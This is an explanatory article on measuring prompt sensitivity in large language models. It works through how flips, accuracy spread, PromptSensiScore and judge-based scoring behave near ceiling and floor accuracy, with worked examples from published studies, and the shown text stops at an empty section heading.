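# Separating lower prompt sensitivity from higher accuracy and ceiling effects

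## What prompt sensitivity is and why a downward trend is hard to read

Prompt sensitivity is the degree to which a large language model's results change when someone rewords or reformats a question without changing what it asks. A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to a written request, called the prompt. A user can phrase the same request politely or curtly, list the answer options in another order, or type a stray space before a colon. A human reader would hardly notice most of these differences, but they have often changed a model's answers. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Sclar and colleagues that formatting changes alone could move a model's score by as much as 76 percentage points. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of about 45 points between the best and worst wordings for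 Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta.

Gaps of that size are a problem for people who compare models, because a published score depends partly on the wording the testers happened to pick, and for ordinary users, who don't know which phrasing will work. Some published results suggest that newer models react less to wording, which would help both groups. But newer models also answer more questions correctly, and a model that is nearly always right has little room for its answers to vary. How much this weakens the evidence depends on exactly what researchers count.

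### Items, prompt variants and accuracy

Most measurements start from a benchmark, a fixed collection of questions or tasks with known correct answers. An *item* is one of those questions or tasks, regardless of its wording. A *prompt variant* is one of several wordings or formats of the same item that should leave the correct answer unchanged. The change can be a complete paraphrase or something tiny. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS" in the text around a multiple-choice question. *Accuracy* is the share of items the model gets right under a given variant.

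*Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a paraphrase changing a model's answer. The original question asks which American actor and comedian, known for playing Newman in *Seinfeld*, also stars in the TV Land series *The Exes*. Llama 3.1, a small open model by current standards, correctly named Wayne Knight. The paraphrase asks for the name of the American actor who played Newman and appears in the same series, and the model replied "Jerry Seinfeld co-star". Both versions ask for the same name, but only the first reply earns a point.

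Rewording a question can easily change its correct answer by accident. Another of their pairs first asks in which city the Blue and White Niles meet, and then at which "geographical location", with Khartoum as the expected answer both times. Someone who answers the second version with "at a confluence in Sudan" has arguably answered it, so the fault may lie with the paraphrase rather than the model. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) uses a workable test, under which a change preserves meaning if it neither alters the expected answer nor removes information needed to find it. Dropping the word "city" looks like a borderline failure of that test. Any count of how often models fail on reworded questions will include some such cases unless the researchers remove them.

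### The same accuracy with different answers

Researchers commonly quantify such comparisons in two ways. The *spread across prompts* is how much a model's overall accuracy differs between prompt variants, reported as either a range (the best accuracy minus the worst) or a standard deviation (how far the accuracies typically lie from their average). A *flip* is a change from correct to incorrect, or the reverse, on one item when only the prompt variant changes. Counting flips requires the result for every item, while the spread can be calculated from the total score for each prompt.

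The two can differ completely. The table gives invented results for Model X, which answers six items under three prompts.

| Item | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C | Does the item flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | correct | correct | no |
| 2 | correct | correct | correct | no |
| 3 | correct | correct | incorrect | yes |
| 4 | correct | incorrect | correct | yes |
| 5 | incorrect | correct | correct | yes |
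| 6 | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect | no |
| **Accuracy** | **4 of 6** | **4 of 6** | **4 of 6** | |

Model X's accuracy is 4/6, or 67 percent, under every prompt, so the range and standard deviation are both 0 points. Wording still affects its results on three of the six items, which flip between prompts, but the bottom row alone doesn't show this. The *unanimity rate*, the share of items on which a model gives the same result under every prompt variant tested, is 3/6, or 50 percent.

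The reason is cancellation. Between prompt A and prompt B the model loses item 4 and gains item 5, and the total stays where it was. In general, suppose that a change of prompt turns *b* items from correct to incorrect and *c* items from incorrect to correct, out of *N* items. Then

- the change in accuracy is (*c* − *b*)/*N*, and
- the share of items that flip is (*b* + *c*)/*N*.

For prompts A and B, *b* = 1 and *c* = 1, so accuracy does not change even though 2 of the 6 items flip. The difference between two counts can never exceed their sum, so accuracy under two prompts can never differ by more than the share of items that flip between them. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) derives a similar bound for multiple-choice questions with rotated answer options, but it counts any change in the chosen option as a flip, including a move from one wrong option to another,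 which is not counted here. A large spread in accuracy therefore proves that many items flip, while a small spread is compatible with almost any number of flips.

The spread can also rank models in the wrong order. For example, Model Y gets items 1 to 3 right under every prompt, item 4 right under A and B only, item 5 right under A only, and item 6 wrong throughout. Its accuracies under A, B and C are 5/6, 4/6 and 3/6, which average 4/6, the same as Model X. Its spread is 83 − 50 = 33 points, but only two items flip. Model Y is therefore much more sensitive than Model X when measured by spread, but less sensitive when measured by flips. This happens because Model Y's flips all go the same way, with prompt A working better than prompt C, whereas for Model X each prompt suits different items.

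The spread is more useful to a tester who wants to know whether a ranking would hold under another template. Flips matter more to someone who will ask one question once, in their own words, because a wrong answer to that question isn't offset by a correct answer to someone else's.

Real models do behave like Model X. Faghih and colleagues had 13 models answer factual and mathematical questions in their original wording and in several checked paraphrases, with randomness in the replies turned off. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the older model GPT-3.5 scored 52.3 percent on the original wordings and 52.7 percent when each question was scored by its most frequent result across wordings. But on 16.5 percent of the questions, the result for the original wording differed from the most frequent one. Not all of these differences are flips, because the grading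 had a third category, "not attempted", and a move from "incorrect" to "not attempted" also counts as a difference. Even with a generous allowance for such cases, many results differed between wordings while the totals were nearly identical.

The cancellation persists in more recent models. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put long stretches of meaningless text before benchmark questions, which differs from rewording them but raises the same measurement issue. GPT-5.5's overall accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose by 0.6 points. After a correction for random variation in the replies, its chance of answering a given question correctly changed by 4.9 points on average, rising on some questions and falling on others.

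### Ceilings and floors

Ceiling and floor effects limit what both flips and the spread can detect. A *ceiling effect* is the loss of visible differences when scores crowd near the top of a scale, as when an exam is so easy that good and excellent students all get full marks. A *floor effect* is the same loss near the bottom.

Suppose a model answers 100 items under each of three prompts, giving 300 answers. An item can only flip between prompts if at least one of its answers is wrong. At an average accuracy of 70 percent, 90 answers are wrong, so up to 90 items could flip. At 98 percent, only six answers are wrong, so at most six items can flip, however strongly the model reacts to wording. The range of accuracies across prompts is limited in the same way. If all the errors fell under one prompt, the accuracies would be 10, 100 and 100 percent at the 70 percent average, a range of 90 points,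 but 94, 100 and 100 percent at the 98 percent average, a range of 6 points. Real models normally stay far below these limits at moderate accuracy, but near 100 percent the limits are so low that almost any model will appear stable.

Prompt sensitivity can also look low when accuracy is near zero. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4.1's chance of answering a question correctly moved by an average of only 1.0 point on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, compared with 5.6 points on GPQA. Its accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam was only 3.8 percent to begin with, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the small movement may partly reflect a floor effect. A ceiling effect is easier to mistake for robustness because the apparent stability comes with good results.

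### Two readings of a falling score

The claim that newer models are less sensitive to wording than older ones seems plausible, since developers now train models on instructions phrased in many different ways. Qin and colleagues found some support for it in a study of 50 open models, where larger models and models fine-tuned to follow instructions were less sensitive. But this result bears on the trend only indirectly, because they compared sizes and training methods rather than release dates, and they measured changes in how combinations of words contribute to a model's answer.

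Researchers who look at the question more directly disagree about whether prompt sensitivity is fading. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, attribute much of the reported problem to rigid scoring of answers. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that a model becomes stable once it masters a task. But Romanou and colleagues report that the sensitivity persists in frontier models, the most capable of their time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, report that agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) remain brittle when someone rephrases their instructions.

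Even if measured sensitivity really has fallen from one model generation to the next, the fall can be read in two ways. On the *indifference reading*, rephrasing questions that are difficult for the model is now less likely to change the outcome. On the *accuracy reading*, the model has only become more accurate, so fewer questions are difficult for it, but phrasing matters as much as before on those that still are.

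A simplified calculation shows how similar lower prompt sensitivity and higher accuracy can look. Suppose an older model gets 60 of 100 items right under any wording, and half of the other 40, or 20 items, flip between right and wrong when the wording changes.

- If the accuracy reading holds, the newer model might be secure on 90 items and flip on half of the remaining 10, which gives 5 flips. The flip rate among insecure items is 5/10 = 50 percent, the same as the older model's 20/40.
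- If the indifference reading holds, the newer model might still be secure on only 60 items and flip on 5 of the other 40. The flip rate among insecure items has dropped from 50 percent to 5/40 = 12.5 percent.

In both cases, the number of flips falls from 20 per 100 items to 5. Testing the newer model on a harder set of questions, where it is secure on only 60 in 100, shows which change occurred. The number of flips returns to 20 if the model has only become more accurate, but stays at about 5 if it has become less sensitive to wording. Real models have no sharp line between secure and insecure items, and both changes can happen at once, so in practice the question is how much of a decline each accounts for.

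The improvement is useful even if higher accuracy explains it. Rephrasing no longer matters to someone whose questions are among the 90 that the newer model has mastered, whatever the cause. But the cause matters a great deal to someone who wants to apply the result to harder work, which people tend to use better models for and where the model will again be wrong part of the time.

Accuracy is the largest of several complications. Measured sensitivity also depends on which prompts the researchers sampled and how many. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), which tests models that score recorded behavior against a written instruction, points out that every additional paraphrase is another opportunity for a result to cross the line between success and failure. *Run-to-run noise*, differences in results when the identical prompt is run again, can also be mistaken for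 sensitivity to wording. When Ok and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol multiple-choice questions, repeating a question changed the answer about as often as reordering its options did. Finally, many comparisons rely on *saturated benchmarks*, tests on which leading models score so close to the maximum that the results hardly separate them. On these tests, the newest models have the least room to show any sensitivity they still have.

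## Why sensitivity scores shrink as accuracy nears 100 percent

When accuracy is high, there are few wrong answers, which limits how large any measure of prompt sensitivity can be, but this limit is loose. Measured sensitivity falls as models improve mainly because the same reaction to wording changes a high score by fewer points than a middling one.

Sensitivity scores shrink as accuracy nears 100 percent mostly because the product *A*(1 − *A*) shrinks, where *A* is a model's average accuracy across prompts, written as a number between 0 and 1. The product is 0.25 at 50 percent accuracy, 0.16 at 80 percent, 0.09 at 90 percent and 0.029 at 97 percent.

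### The strict limit

Take a model's accuracies under several prompts. Their variance, which is the square of their standard deviation, equals the average of the squared accuracies minus *A*². Squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger, so the average of the squares is at most *A*. Therefore

variance ≤ *A* − *A*² = *A*(1 − *A*).

*Sidelining the mean* (Mestdagh, 2017) derives the same limit differently, for psychological measurements on a bounded scale. If two values lie between the ends of the scale, moving them apart by equal amounts raises the variance without changing the mean. Repeating this step leaves at most one value away from the ends. For a given mean, the variance is therefore largest when every prompt, with at most one exception, either works perfectly or fails completely.

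At a mean accuracy of *A* = 0.97, the standard deviation across prompts can't exceed √(0.97 × 0.03) = 0.17, or 17 points. Reaching that limit would take something like 97 prompts at 100 percent and three at zero. The limit is lower with fewer prompts. Near the top of the scale, Mestdagh's formula for the largest possible range is *K*(1 − *A*) for *K* prompts, so 12 prompts averaging 97 percent can still differ by 12 × 3 = 36 points, with eleven at 100 percent and one at 64.

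Observed spreads are much smaller than average accuracy allows. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, tested models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and found accuracies between 83.9 and 85.3 percent across four prompts. That is a range of 1.4 points, but with four prompts and an average error of about 15 percent, the range could have been as large as 4 × 15 = 60 points. The spread must vanish as accuracy reaches 100 percent, but this limit doesn't explain why a model at 97 percent shows a spread of one point rather than ten.

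### Equal shifts in log-odds

The shrinkage is easier to explain by measuring the effect of a wording change in *log-odds*. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. An accuracy of 50 percent gives odds of 1 and log-odds of 0, and 97 percent gives odds of 32.3 and log-odds of about 3.5. Unlike accuracy, which stops at 100 percent, log-odds have no upper limit.

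Suppose that a helpful wording adds 0.3 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e^0.3 = 1.35.

- At 50 percent accuracy, the odds rise from 1 to 1.35, and accuracy rises to 1.35/2.35 = 57.4 percent.
- At 97 percent accuracy, the odds rise from 32.3 to 43.6, and accuracy rises to 43.6/44.6 = 97.8 percent.

The same push is worth more than 7 points to the weaker model and less than 1 point to the stronger one. The general rule comes from the curve that turns log-odds *L* into accuracy, *A* = 1/(1 + e^−*L*). Its slope is *A*(1 − *A*), so a small shift *d* in log-odds moves accuracy by about *A*(1 − *A*) × *d*. If a model's log-odds have a standard deviation of 0.3 across prompts, its accuracy has a standard deviation of

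- 0.25 × 0.3 = 7.5 points at 50 percent,
- 0.16 × 0.3 = 4.8 points at 80 percent,
- 0.09 × 0.3 = 2.7 points at 90 percent, and
- 0.029 × 0.3 = 0.9 points at 97 percent.

The spread falls by almost nine tenths although the model reacts to wording exactly as much as before.

There is some evidence that log-odds are a sensible scale for measuring the effects of prompts. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) built PromptEval, a method that estimates a model's accuracy under a hundred or more prompts from a small fraction of the possible runs. In its simplest form, each prompt has one number for how well it works, each item has one number for how hard it is, and the log-odds of a correct answer are the difference between the two. This is the Rasch model from educational testing, with prompts in place of students. On three benchmarks, even this simple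 form estimated the distribution of accuracies across prompts much better than averaging the same results. However, Maia Polo and colleagues fitted the method separately to each model and task and didn't test whether the effects of prompts stay the same size in log-odds when a better model replaces a worse one, so this remains an assumption.

Some logarithmic scales also shrink sensitivity scores as accuracy nears 100 percent. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, define sensitivity as the change in the log-probability of the correct next token (a word or piece of a word) between two prompts. Log-probability has no lower limit but cannot exceed zero, the logarithm of 1. A shift *d* in log-odds changes the log-probability by about (1 − *p*) × *d*, where *p* is the probability of the correct token. A shift of 0.3 therefore changes the log-probability by about 0.15 when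 *p* is 0.5, but by only about 0.009 when *p* is 0.97.

Compression near 100 percent makes some reassuring results hard to interpret. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that frontier models scored 97 to 99 percent on questions from the US law school admission test whether they received no special prompt, an expert persona or a constrained format. The differences on 1,037 questions were negligible, and the paper concludes that prompt design neither improves nor degrades the performance of reasoning models on this test. That conclusion is fair for the LSAT, but models that reacted noticeably to wording on harder questions could have produced much the same scores. A standard deviation of 0.3 in log-odds across prompts would amount to only 0.9 percentage points at 97 percent accuracy and 0.3 at 99 percent, or about nine and three questions out of 1,037.

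*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) reports that, across 132,000 prompt variations, prompts with higher average performance are also more stable when their style changes, and calls this a scaling law. The ceiling alone would produce such a relation wherever scores lie in the upper half of the scale, so establishing the law as a fact about good prompts requires a comparison at equal accuracy.

### How often items flip

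Flips need a separate calculation because they can cancel out in the total score. Each result scores 1 if correct and 0 if incorrect. For two prompt variants with the same accuracy, *A*, the *within-item correlation*, *r*, measures how strongly correctness under one variant predicts correctness under the other on the same item. It is 1 if no item flips and 0 if the two variants' results are independent.

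1. The variance of a right-or-wrong result is *A*(1 − *A*), so the covariance between the two variants is *r* × *A*(1 − *A*).
2. The share of items correct under both variants is therefore *A*² + *r* × *A*(1 − *A*).
3. Subtracting this from *A* gives the share correct under the first variant only, which is (1 − *r*) × *A*(1 − *A*).
4. The share correct under the second variant only is the same, so the share of items that flip is 2(1 − *r*) × *A*(1 − *A*).

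With *r* = 0.5, two prompts disagree on 25 percent of items at 50 percent accuracy and on 2.9 percent at 97 percent. The formula can also be solved for *r*. Model X in the earlier table had an accuracy of 4/6, and any two of its prompts disagreed on 2 of the 6 items. Since 2*A*(1 − *A*) is 4/9, 1 − *r* is (1/3)/(4/9) = 0.75, and *r* is 0.25. We can call 1 − *r* the *prompt share of variance*, the share of variation in correctness that comes from flips rather than from differences in item difficulty.

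Researchers who compare image classifiers with people encountered the same arithmetic earlier. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out that two observers who are each 95 percent accurate will agree on 90.5 percent of items even if their errors are unrelated. This is the *r* = 0 case, where the formula gives 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5 percent disagreement. The usual remedy is Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds the level expected from accuracy alone. When both accuracies are equal, kappa equals *r*. But *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) notes that kappa is undefined when both observers are perfect, because there are no errors to compare.

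Accuracy fixes the total variance of right-or-wrong results, but not how much comes from differences in question difficulty and how much from inconsistent answers to the same question. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from NIST, the US standards institute, describes a set of models that averaged roughly 83 percent on each of two tasks, one about simple tables and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. The models were more consistent on any given table question than on any given logic question, and the table questions varied more in difficulty. A ceiling effect can't explain this difference, because accuracy was about the same on both tasks. The comparison concerns inconsistency on the same question in general, rather than rewording in particular, but the variance divides in the same way.

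Holding *r* constant is a convenient way to define an unchanged reaction to wording, but other definitions are also reasonable. Suppose instead that a model answers an item correctly whenever a hidden score with a bell-shaped distribution passes a threshold. If the item accounts for about 71 percent of the variance in this score and the wording for the rest, *r* is 0.50 at 50 percent accuracy. Lowering the threshold until accuracy reaches 97 percent, with nothing else changed, reduces *r* to about 0.33, and 3.9 percent of items flip, compared with 2.9 percent if *r* had stayed at 0.50. The number of flips still falls sharply as accuracy rises, but the prompt share of variance rises from 0.50 to 0.67. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), an earlier comparison of neural networks with people, gives a similar warning about kappa, which corrects for accuracy but still depends on it.

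### Two scaling rules

Accuracy can vary across prompts in two ways. A prompt may help or hurt on all items alike, which is a *shared shift*. Or each item may react to wording in its own way (*independent flips*), so that two prompts' totals differ only because the gains and losses don't quite cancel.

For shared shifts, the standard deviation across prompts is *A*(1 − *A*) × *s*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the overall log-odds. For independent flips, start from an item's own chance of success over all wordings, *p*. The variance of its result is *p*(1 − *p*), which averages (1 − *r*) × *A*(1 − *A*) over the items. A prompt's accuracy is an average over *N* items, so its variance is that amount divided by *N*, and the standard deviation is

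√[(1 − *r*) × *A*(1 − *A*)/*N*].

The spread is proportional to *A*(1 − *A*) under shared shifts and to the square root of *A*(1 − *A*) under independent flips, where *A* is accuracy. As accuracy rises from 50 to 97 percent, the spread falls to 12 percent of its original size under shared shifts (0.029/0.25), but only to 34 percent under independent flips (√0.12).

This difference matters when correcting for accuracy by division. If the spread comes from independent flips and a researcher divides it by *A*(1 − *A*), the model at 97 percent will look about three times as sensitive as the model at 50 percent, even though *r* is the same. If the spread comes from shared shifts and the researcher divides by its square root, √(*A*(1 − *A*)), the more accurate model will look about a third as sensitive. Either mistake could make sensitivity appear to change between model generations when it has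 not.

The number of test items helps distinguish the mechanisms. Messing separates a prompt's effect on all items from effects that vary by item, and shows that adding items averages out only the latter. If scores still vary across prompts on a very large benchmark, that variation must come mostly from effects common to all items.

Maia Polo and colleagues ran 15 open models on MMLU under 100 prompt templates. They found a relatively small range of accuracies over the whole exam, but an average range of around 10 points within single subjects for most models. The exam has about 14,000 questions, or 246 per subject on average. If accuracy is 60 percent and *r* is 0.5, independent flips would give a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.24/246) = 2.2 points within a subject and √(0.5 × 0.24/14,000) = 0.3 points over the exam. The best and worst of 100 prompts typically lie about five standard deviations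 apart, so the expected ranges are about 11 points and 1.5 points. Independent flips alone could therefore explain the contrast, though templates that suit some subjects and not others would also produce it.

The choice of scale also matters in Messing, where prompt wording accounted for 2.7 percent of the variance in the estimated MMLU score on the ordinary accuracy scale and 6.1 percent in a model based on log-odds. If accuracies of about 85 percent compress the effects of prompts, the share should increase in this way. But the increase doesn't cleanly measure the compression, because changing the scale also alters the other sources of variance.

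In the middle of the scale, accuracy has little effect on the expected spread under either rule. *SCORE* (2025), a test of consistency across prompts and answer orders, found no strong correlation between a model's accuracy and the range of its accuracies. In its example, two Mistral models varied by 2.3 to 3.2 points across prompts on MATH, a set of competition problems, although the larger model averaged 70.9 percent and the smaller one 40.7. But *A*(1 − *A*) is 0.206 for the larger model and 0.241 for the smaller, so the larger model's spread is expected to be only 15 percent smaller under shared shifts and 8 percent smaller under independent flips. Comparing models at these two accuracies therefore can't show whether there is a ceiling effect at higher ones.

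### Floors and guessing

*A*(1 − *A*) is zero when accuracy is 0 or 100 percent and largest at 50 percent, so sensitivity plotted against accuracy forms a hump. A weak model that improves from 5 to 50 percent accuracy will appear to become more sensitive to wording, then less sensitive as it improves further, even though its underlying reaction to wording stays the same.

Guessing moves the hump on multiple-choice tests. With four options, a model that knows nothing still scores about 25 percent, so only the part of its score above chance can respond to a better prompt. If *c* is the chance level and a shift in log-odds acts only on the ability to find the answer without guessing, the shift moves accuracy by about

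(*A* − *c*)(1 − *A*)/(1 − *c*) × *d*.

With four answer options and a standard deviation of 0.3 in log-odds, the spread in accuracy is zero at 25 percent accuracy, 1.4 percentage points at 30 percent, and largest at 62.5 percent, where it is 5.6 points. At 97 percent it is 0.9 points, the same as it would be without guessing. Correcting for chance therefore matters a great deal when one of the models is weak, but hardly at all when accuracy is near 100 percent.

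How often a model's guesses flip between right and wrong depends on how it guesses. If it effectively picks one of four options at random for each wording, it will flip on 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5 percent of the items it doesn't know. If it always picks the first option, it won't flip as long as the options stay in the same order. A model with low accuracy can therefore have very high or very low sensitivity.

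*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared accuracy with the share of answers that stayed consistent under paraphrase, and its results fit the hump. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), more accurate models were less consistent, with a correlation of −0.51. Among larger models, more accurate ones were more consistent, with a correlation of 0.79. Together the points form a "U", which is the hump upside down. The paper interprets the rise among larger models as a sign that they generalize better across wordings. That may be true, but higher accuracy alone would also make their answers more consistent.

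Models with similar accuracy can still differ in prompt sensitivity. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), a study of medical questions, found no clear positive correlation between consistency and accuracy. Gemma 2 gave stable answers that were systematically wrong, while Llama 3.2 had the highest accuracy on most of the datasets, between 49 and 65 percent, but only moderate consistency. *A*(1 − *A*) barely changes in that range, so differences between models come mostly from the within-item correlation, along with any tendency to repeat the same wrong answer.

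Measures that compare the answers themselves, rather than whether they are correct, can lack a floor effect. Two wrong answers to an open-ended mathematics problem will often differ, so a model that gets every problem wrong can still look unstable. This may be part of why consistency in *SCORE* rose with accuracy while the range did not, and why no model in that test exceeded 69.8 percent consistency on MATH.

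### What happens to the common measures

The table shows how the usual measures change when accuracy rises but the reaction to wording stays the same. The rows for shared shifts assume a standard deviation of 0.3 in log-odds, and the other rows assume a within-item correlation of 0.5. All rows assume no guessing.

| Measure | 50% accuracy | 80% | 90% | 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, shared shifts | 7.5 points | 4.8 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
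| Standard deviation, independent flips, 200 items | 2.5 points | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Average range over three prompts, shared shifts | 12.7 points | 8.1 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| PromptSensiScore | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Unanimity rate over three variants | 62.5% | 76.0% | 86.5% | 95.6% |

The range is roughly the standard deviation times a factor that grows with the number of prompts (about 1.7 for three prompts and 3.3 for 12, if their effects are normally distributed). The unanimity rate measures stability, so it rises as accuracy nears 100 percent. With three variants, an item that isn't unanimous differs on exactly two of the three possible pairs, so the unanimity rate is 1 minus 1.5 times the average share of flips, or 1 − 3(1 − *r*) × *A*(1 − *A*). With more variants, the rate is lower at every accuracy but still approaches 100 percent at the ceiling. Ratios of one accuracy to another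 have a related weakness, since they approach 1 when both accuracies are high.

PromptSensiScore comes from Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, who wanted a measure that changes on individual items couldn't escape by cancelling out. For each item, it is the average absolute difference in score between all pairs of prompts, and the final figure is the average over items. Suppose that an item is correct under *k* of *K* prompts. Then *k*(*K* − *k*) of the *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs differ, so the item's score is

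2*k*(*K* − *k*)/[*K*(*K* − 1)].

For an item answered correctly under *k* of *K* prompts, PromptSensiScore is 2*k*(*K* − *k*)/[*K*(*K* − 1)], exactly twice the sample variance of the *K* ones and zeros. (If the variance is calculated by dividing by *K* instead of *K* − 1, the factor is slightly more than two.) Zhuo and colleagues' examples match this formula, with 11 correct results out of 12 giving 0.17 and 9 out of 12 giving 0.41. On right-or-wrong answers, PromptSensiScore is therefore the average share of items that flip between two prompts, or about 2(1 − *r*) × *A*(1 − *A*). This avoids the cancellation problem, but the *A*(1 − *A*) factor still shrinks the score as accuracy nears 100 percent.

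Zhuo and colleagues generally regard a model as highly robust when its score is below 0.1, but high accuracy alone can produce a score that low. With a within-item correlation of 0.5, any model above about 89 percent accuracy will qualify. Above about 95 percent, even a model with a correlation of zero will qualify, although its success on an item under one wording would not help predict its success under another.

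The main experiment in *ProSA* covered eight open models, four datasets and 12 prompts per dataset. On the three easier datasets, PromptSensiScore fell roughly in a straight line as accuracy rose, and Zhuo and colleagues concluded that models can combine high performance with low sensitivity. But when *r* is constant, 2(1 − *r*) × *A*(1 − *A*) also falls as accuracy rises above 50 percent, and with only eight models its gentle curve would be hard to distinguish from a line. Zhuo and colleagues also found that models were more confident on items with a low PromptSensiScore, meaning that the most probable answer was well ahead of the others. This would be expected if a model's answer changes only when rewording shifts the probabilities enough to put a different answer first.

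Another of their experiments gives better evidence of a real change. Adding worked examples to the prompt noticeably reduced the sensitivity of Qwen1.5 models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, even where it didn't significantly improve accuracy. If accuracy stays about the same, so does *A*(1 − *A*), so a fall in PromptSensiScore must come from a higher within-item correlation.

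Accuracy can also hide differences in the opposite direction. Zhuo and colleagues report the accuracies and PromptSensiScores of five models on the programming problems of HumanEval. They did not calculate the prompt share of variance, but dividing each score by 2*A*(1 − *A*), where *A* is the model's accuracy, approximates it. For GPT-4o, the share is 0.15/(2 × 0.798 × 0.202) = 0.46.

| Model | Accuracy | PromptSensiScore | Prompt share of variance |
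|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.8% | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.4% | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70.8% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 57.9% | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.7% | 0.10 | 0.20 |

GPT-4o and Qwen1.5 72B have the same PromptSensiScore, but the share of variation due to wording is about 1.5 times as large for GPT-4o. The two most accurate models have the largest such shares. Zhuo and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B tended to fail under every template on problems that were hard for it, whereas GPT-4o often solved such problems under some templates and not others. Part of Llama's apparent robustness was therefore consistent failure, and a programmer willing to rephrase a request would have had more success with GPT-4o.

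## Standard deviations across prompt templates

PromptSensiScore tracks individual items, but many studies report only the standard deviation of a model's overall accuracy across prompt templates, the fixed wordings into which testers insert each question. Hua and colleagues provide some of the clearest evidence that this figure is small for modern models. They argue that earlier studies mistook scoring errors for sensitivity, and they are largely right about the scoring errors. Their results also seem to show that more accurate models are steadier, but this advantage disappears after correcting for accuracy.

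### Scoring errors that look like sensitivity

Hua and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on six benchmarks, with 12 templates per benchmark. Four were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Ministral), and three were proprietary (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). The multiple-choice templates differed in their instructions, in whether letters or numbers labeled the options, and in how the model should state its choice. The models always picked the most probable next token, which should remove most run-to-run noise.

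Log-likelihood scoring, the conventional method for multiple-choice questions, takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the prompt, so it needs no written reply. Hua and colleagues compared this with letting the model reply freely and asking a second language model, the *judge*, whether the reply matches the correct answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the judge in most of their experiments.

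On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 25 to 90 percent, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a judge scored the model's written replies, accuracy was about 90 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The larger standard deviation almost certainly reflects a failure of scoring. If the twelve accuracies had been spaced evenly between 25 and 90 percent, their standard deviation would have been about 20 points, so many of them must have been close to the two ends. Guessing among four options would give 25 percent. One template asks for a reply of the form "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction will start with "I", so the probabilities it gives to the bare options may reveal little about its choice.

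The benefit comes from scoring answers accurately, not from using a language model to do it. On MATH, where the conventional scorer simplifies expressions and recognizes equivalent ones, both methods gave similarly small standard deviations.

Model rankings also became more stable, though not everywhere. Hua and colleagues calculated the average rank correlation between templates, which is 1 if every template puts the models in the same order. For the four open models, it rose from 0.30 with log-likelihood scoring to 0.92 with a judge on ARC-Challenge, but reached only 0.50 on GPQA. The GPQA correlation was 0.90 for all seven models, but adding three stronger models makes a stable ranking easier to achieve. Among similar models, a different template could still change which one ranks first.

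To check the judge, three students graded 600 replies per benchmark, covering 50 questions under all 12 templates. On ARC-Challenge, their majority verdict had a Cohen's kappa of 0.98 with the judge, which means the verdicts differed on only about two replies. Agreement was weaker on NarrativeQA, whose questions about stories have free-form answers, with a kappa of 0.67.

Even a good judge can distort a small standard deviation. On ARC-Challenge, Gemini 2.0 Flash had a standard deviation of 2.0 points and an average accuracy of 95.1 percent when it judged its own replies, compared with 0.5 points and 95.9 percent when GPT-4o mini judged them. Hua and colleagues describe the results from the two judges as consistent, since the average accuracies hardly changed. If Gemini's judgments had lowered its accuracy by about 7 points under just one template, that would explain the larger standard deviation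 and most of the lower average.

Judges can themselves be sensitive to wording. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges 880 items under two differently worded instructions. When the task was to judge whether a statement was true, rewording the instruction reduced agreement by 5.7 points more than repeating it did. When the task was to rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, the loss was 18.1 points. Hua and colleagues' judges had an easier task, since they only had to compare the reply with a correct answer they were given, and their instructions stayed the same within each benchmark. The *JudgeSense* results are therefore mainly a warning about tasks without a reference answer. In one such task, rating the safety of replies, Messing found that the choice of judge accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance in the estimated score, and prompt wording for less than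 0.5 percent.

### Correcting for accuracy

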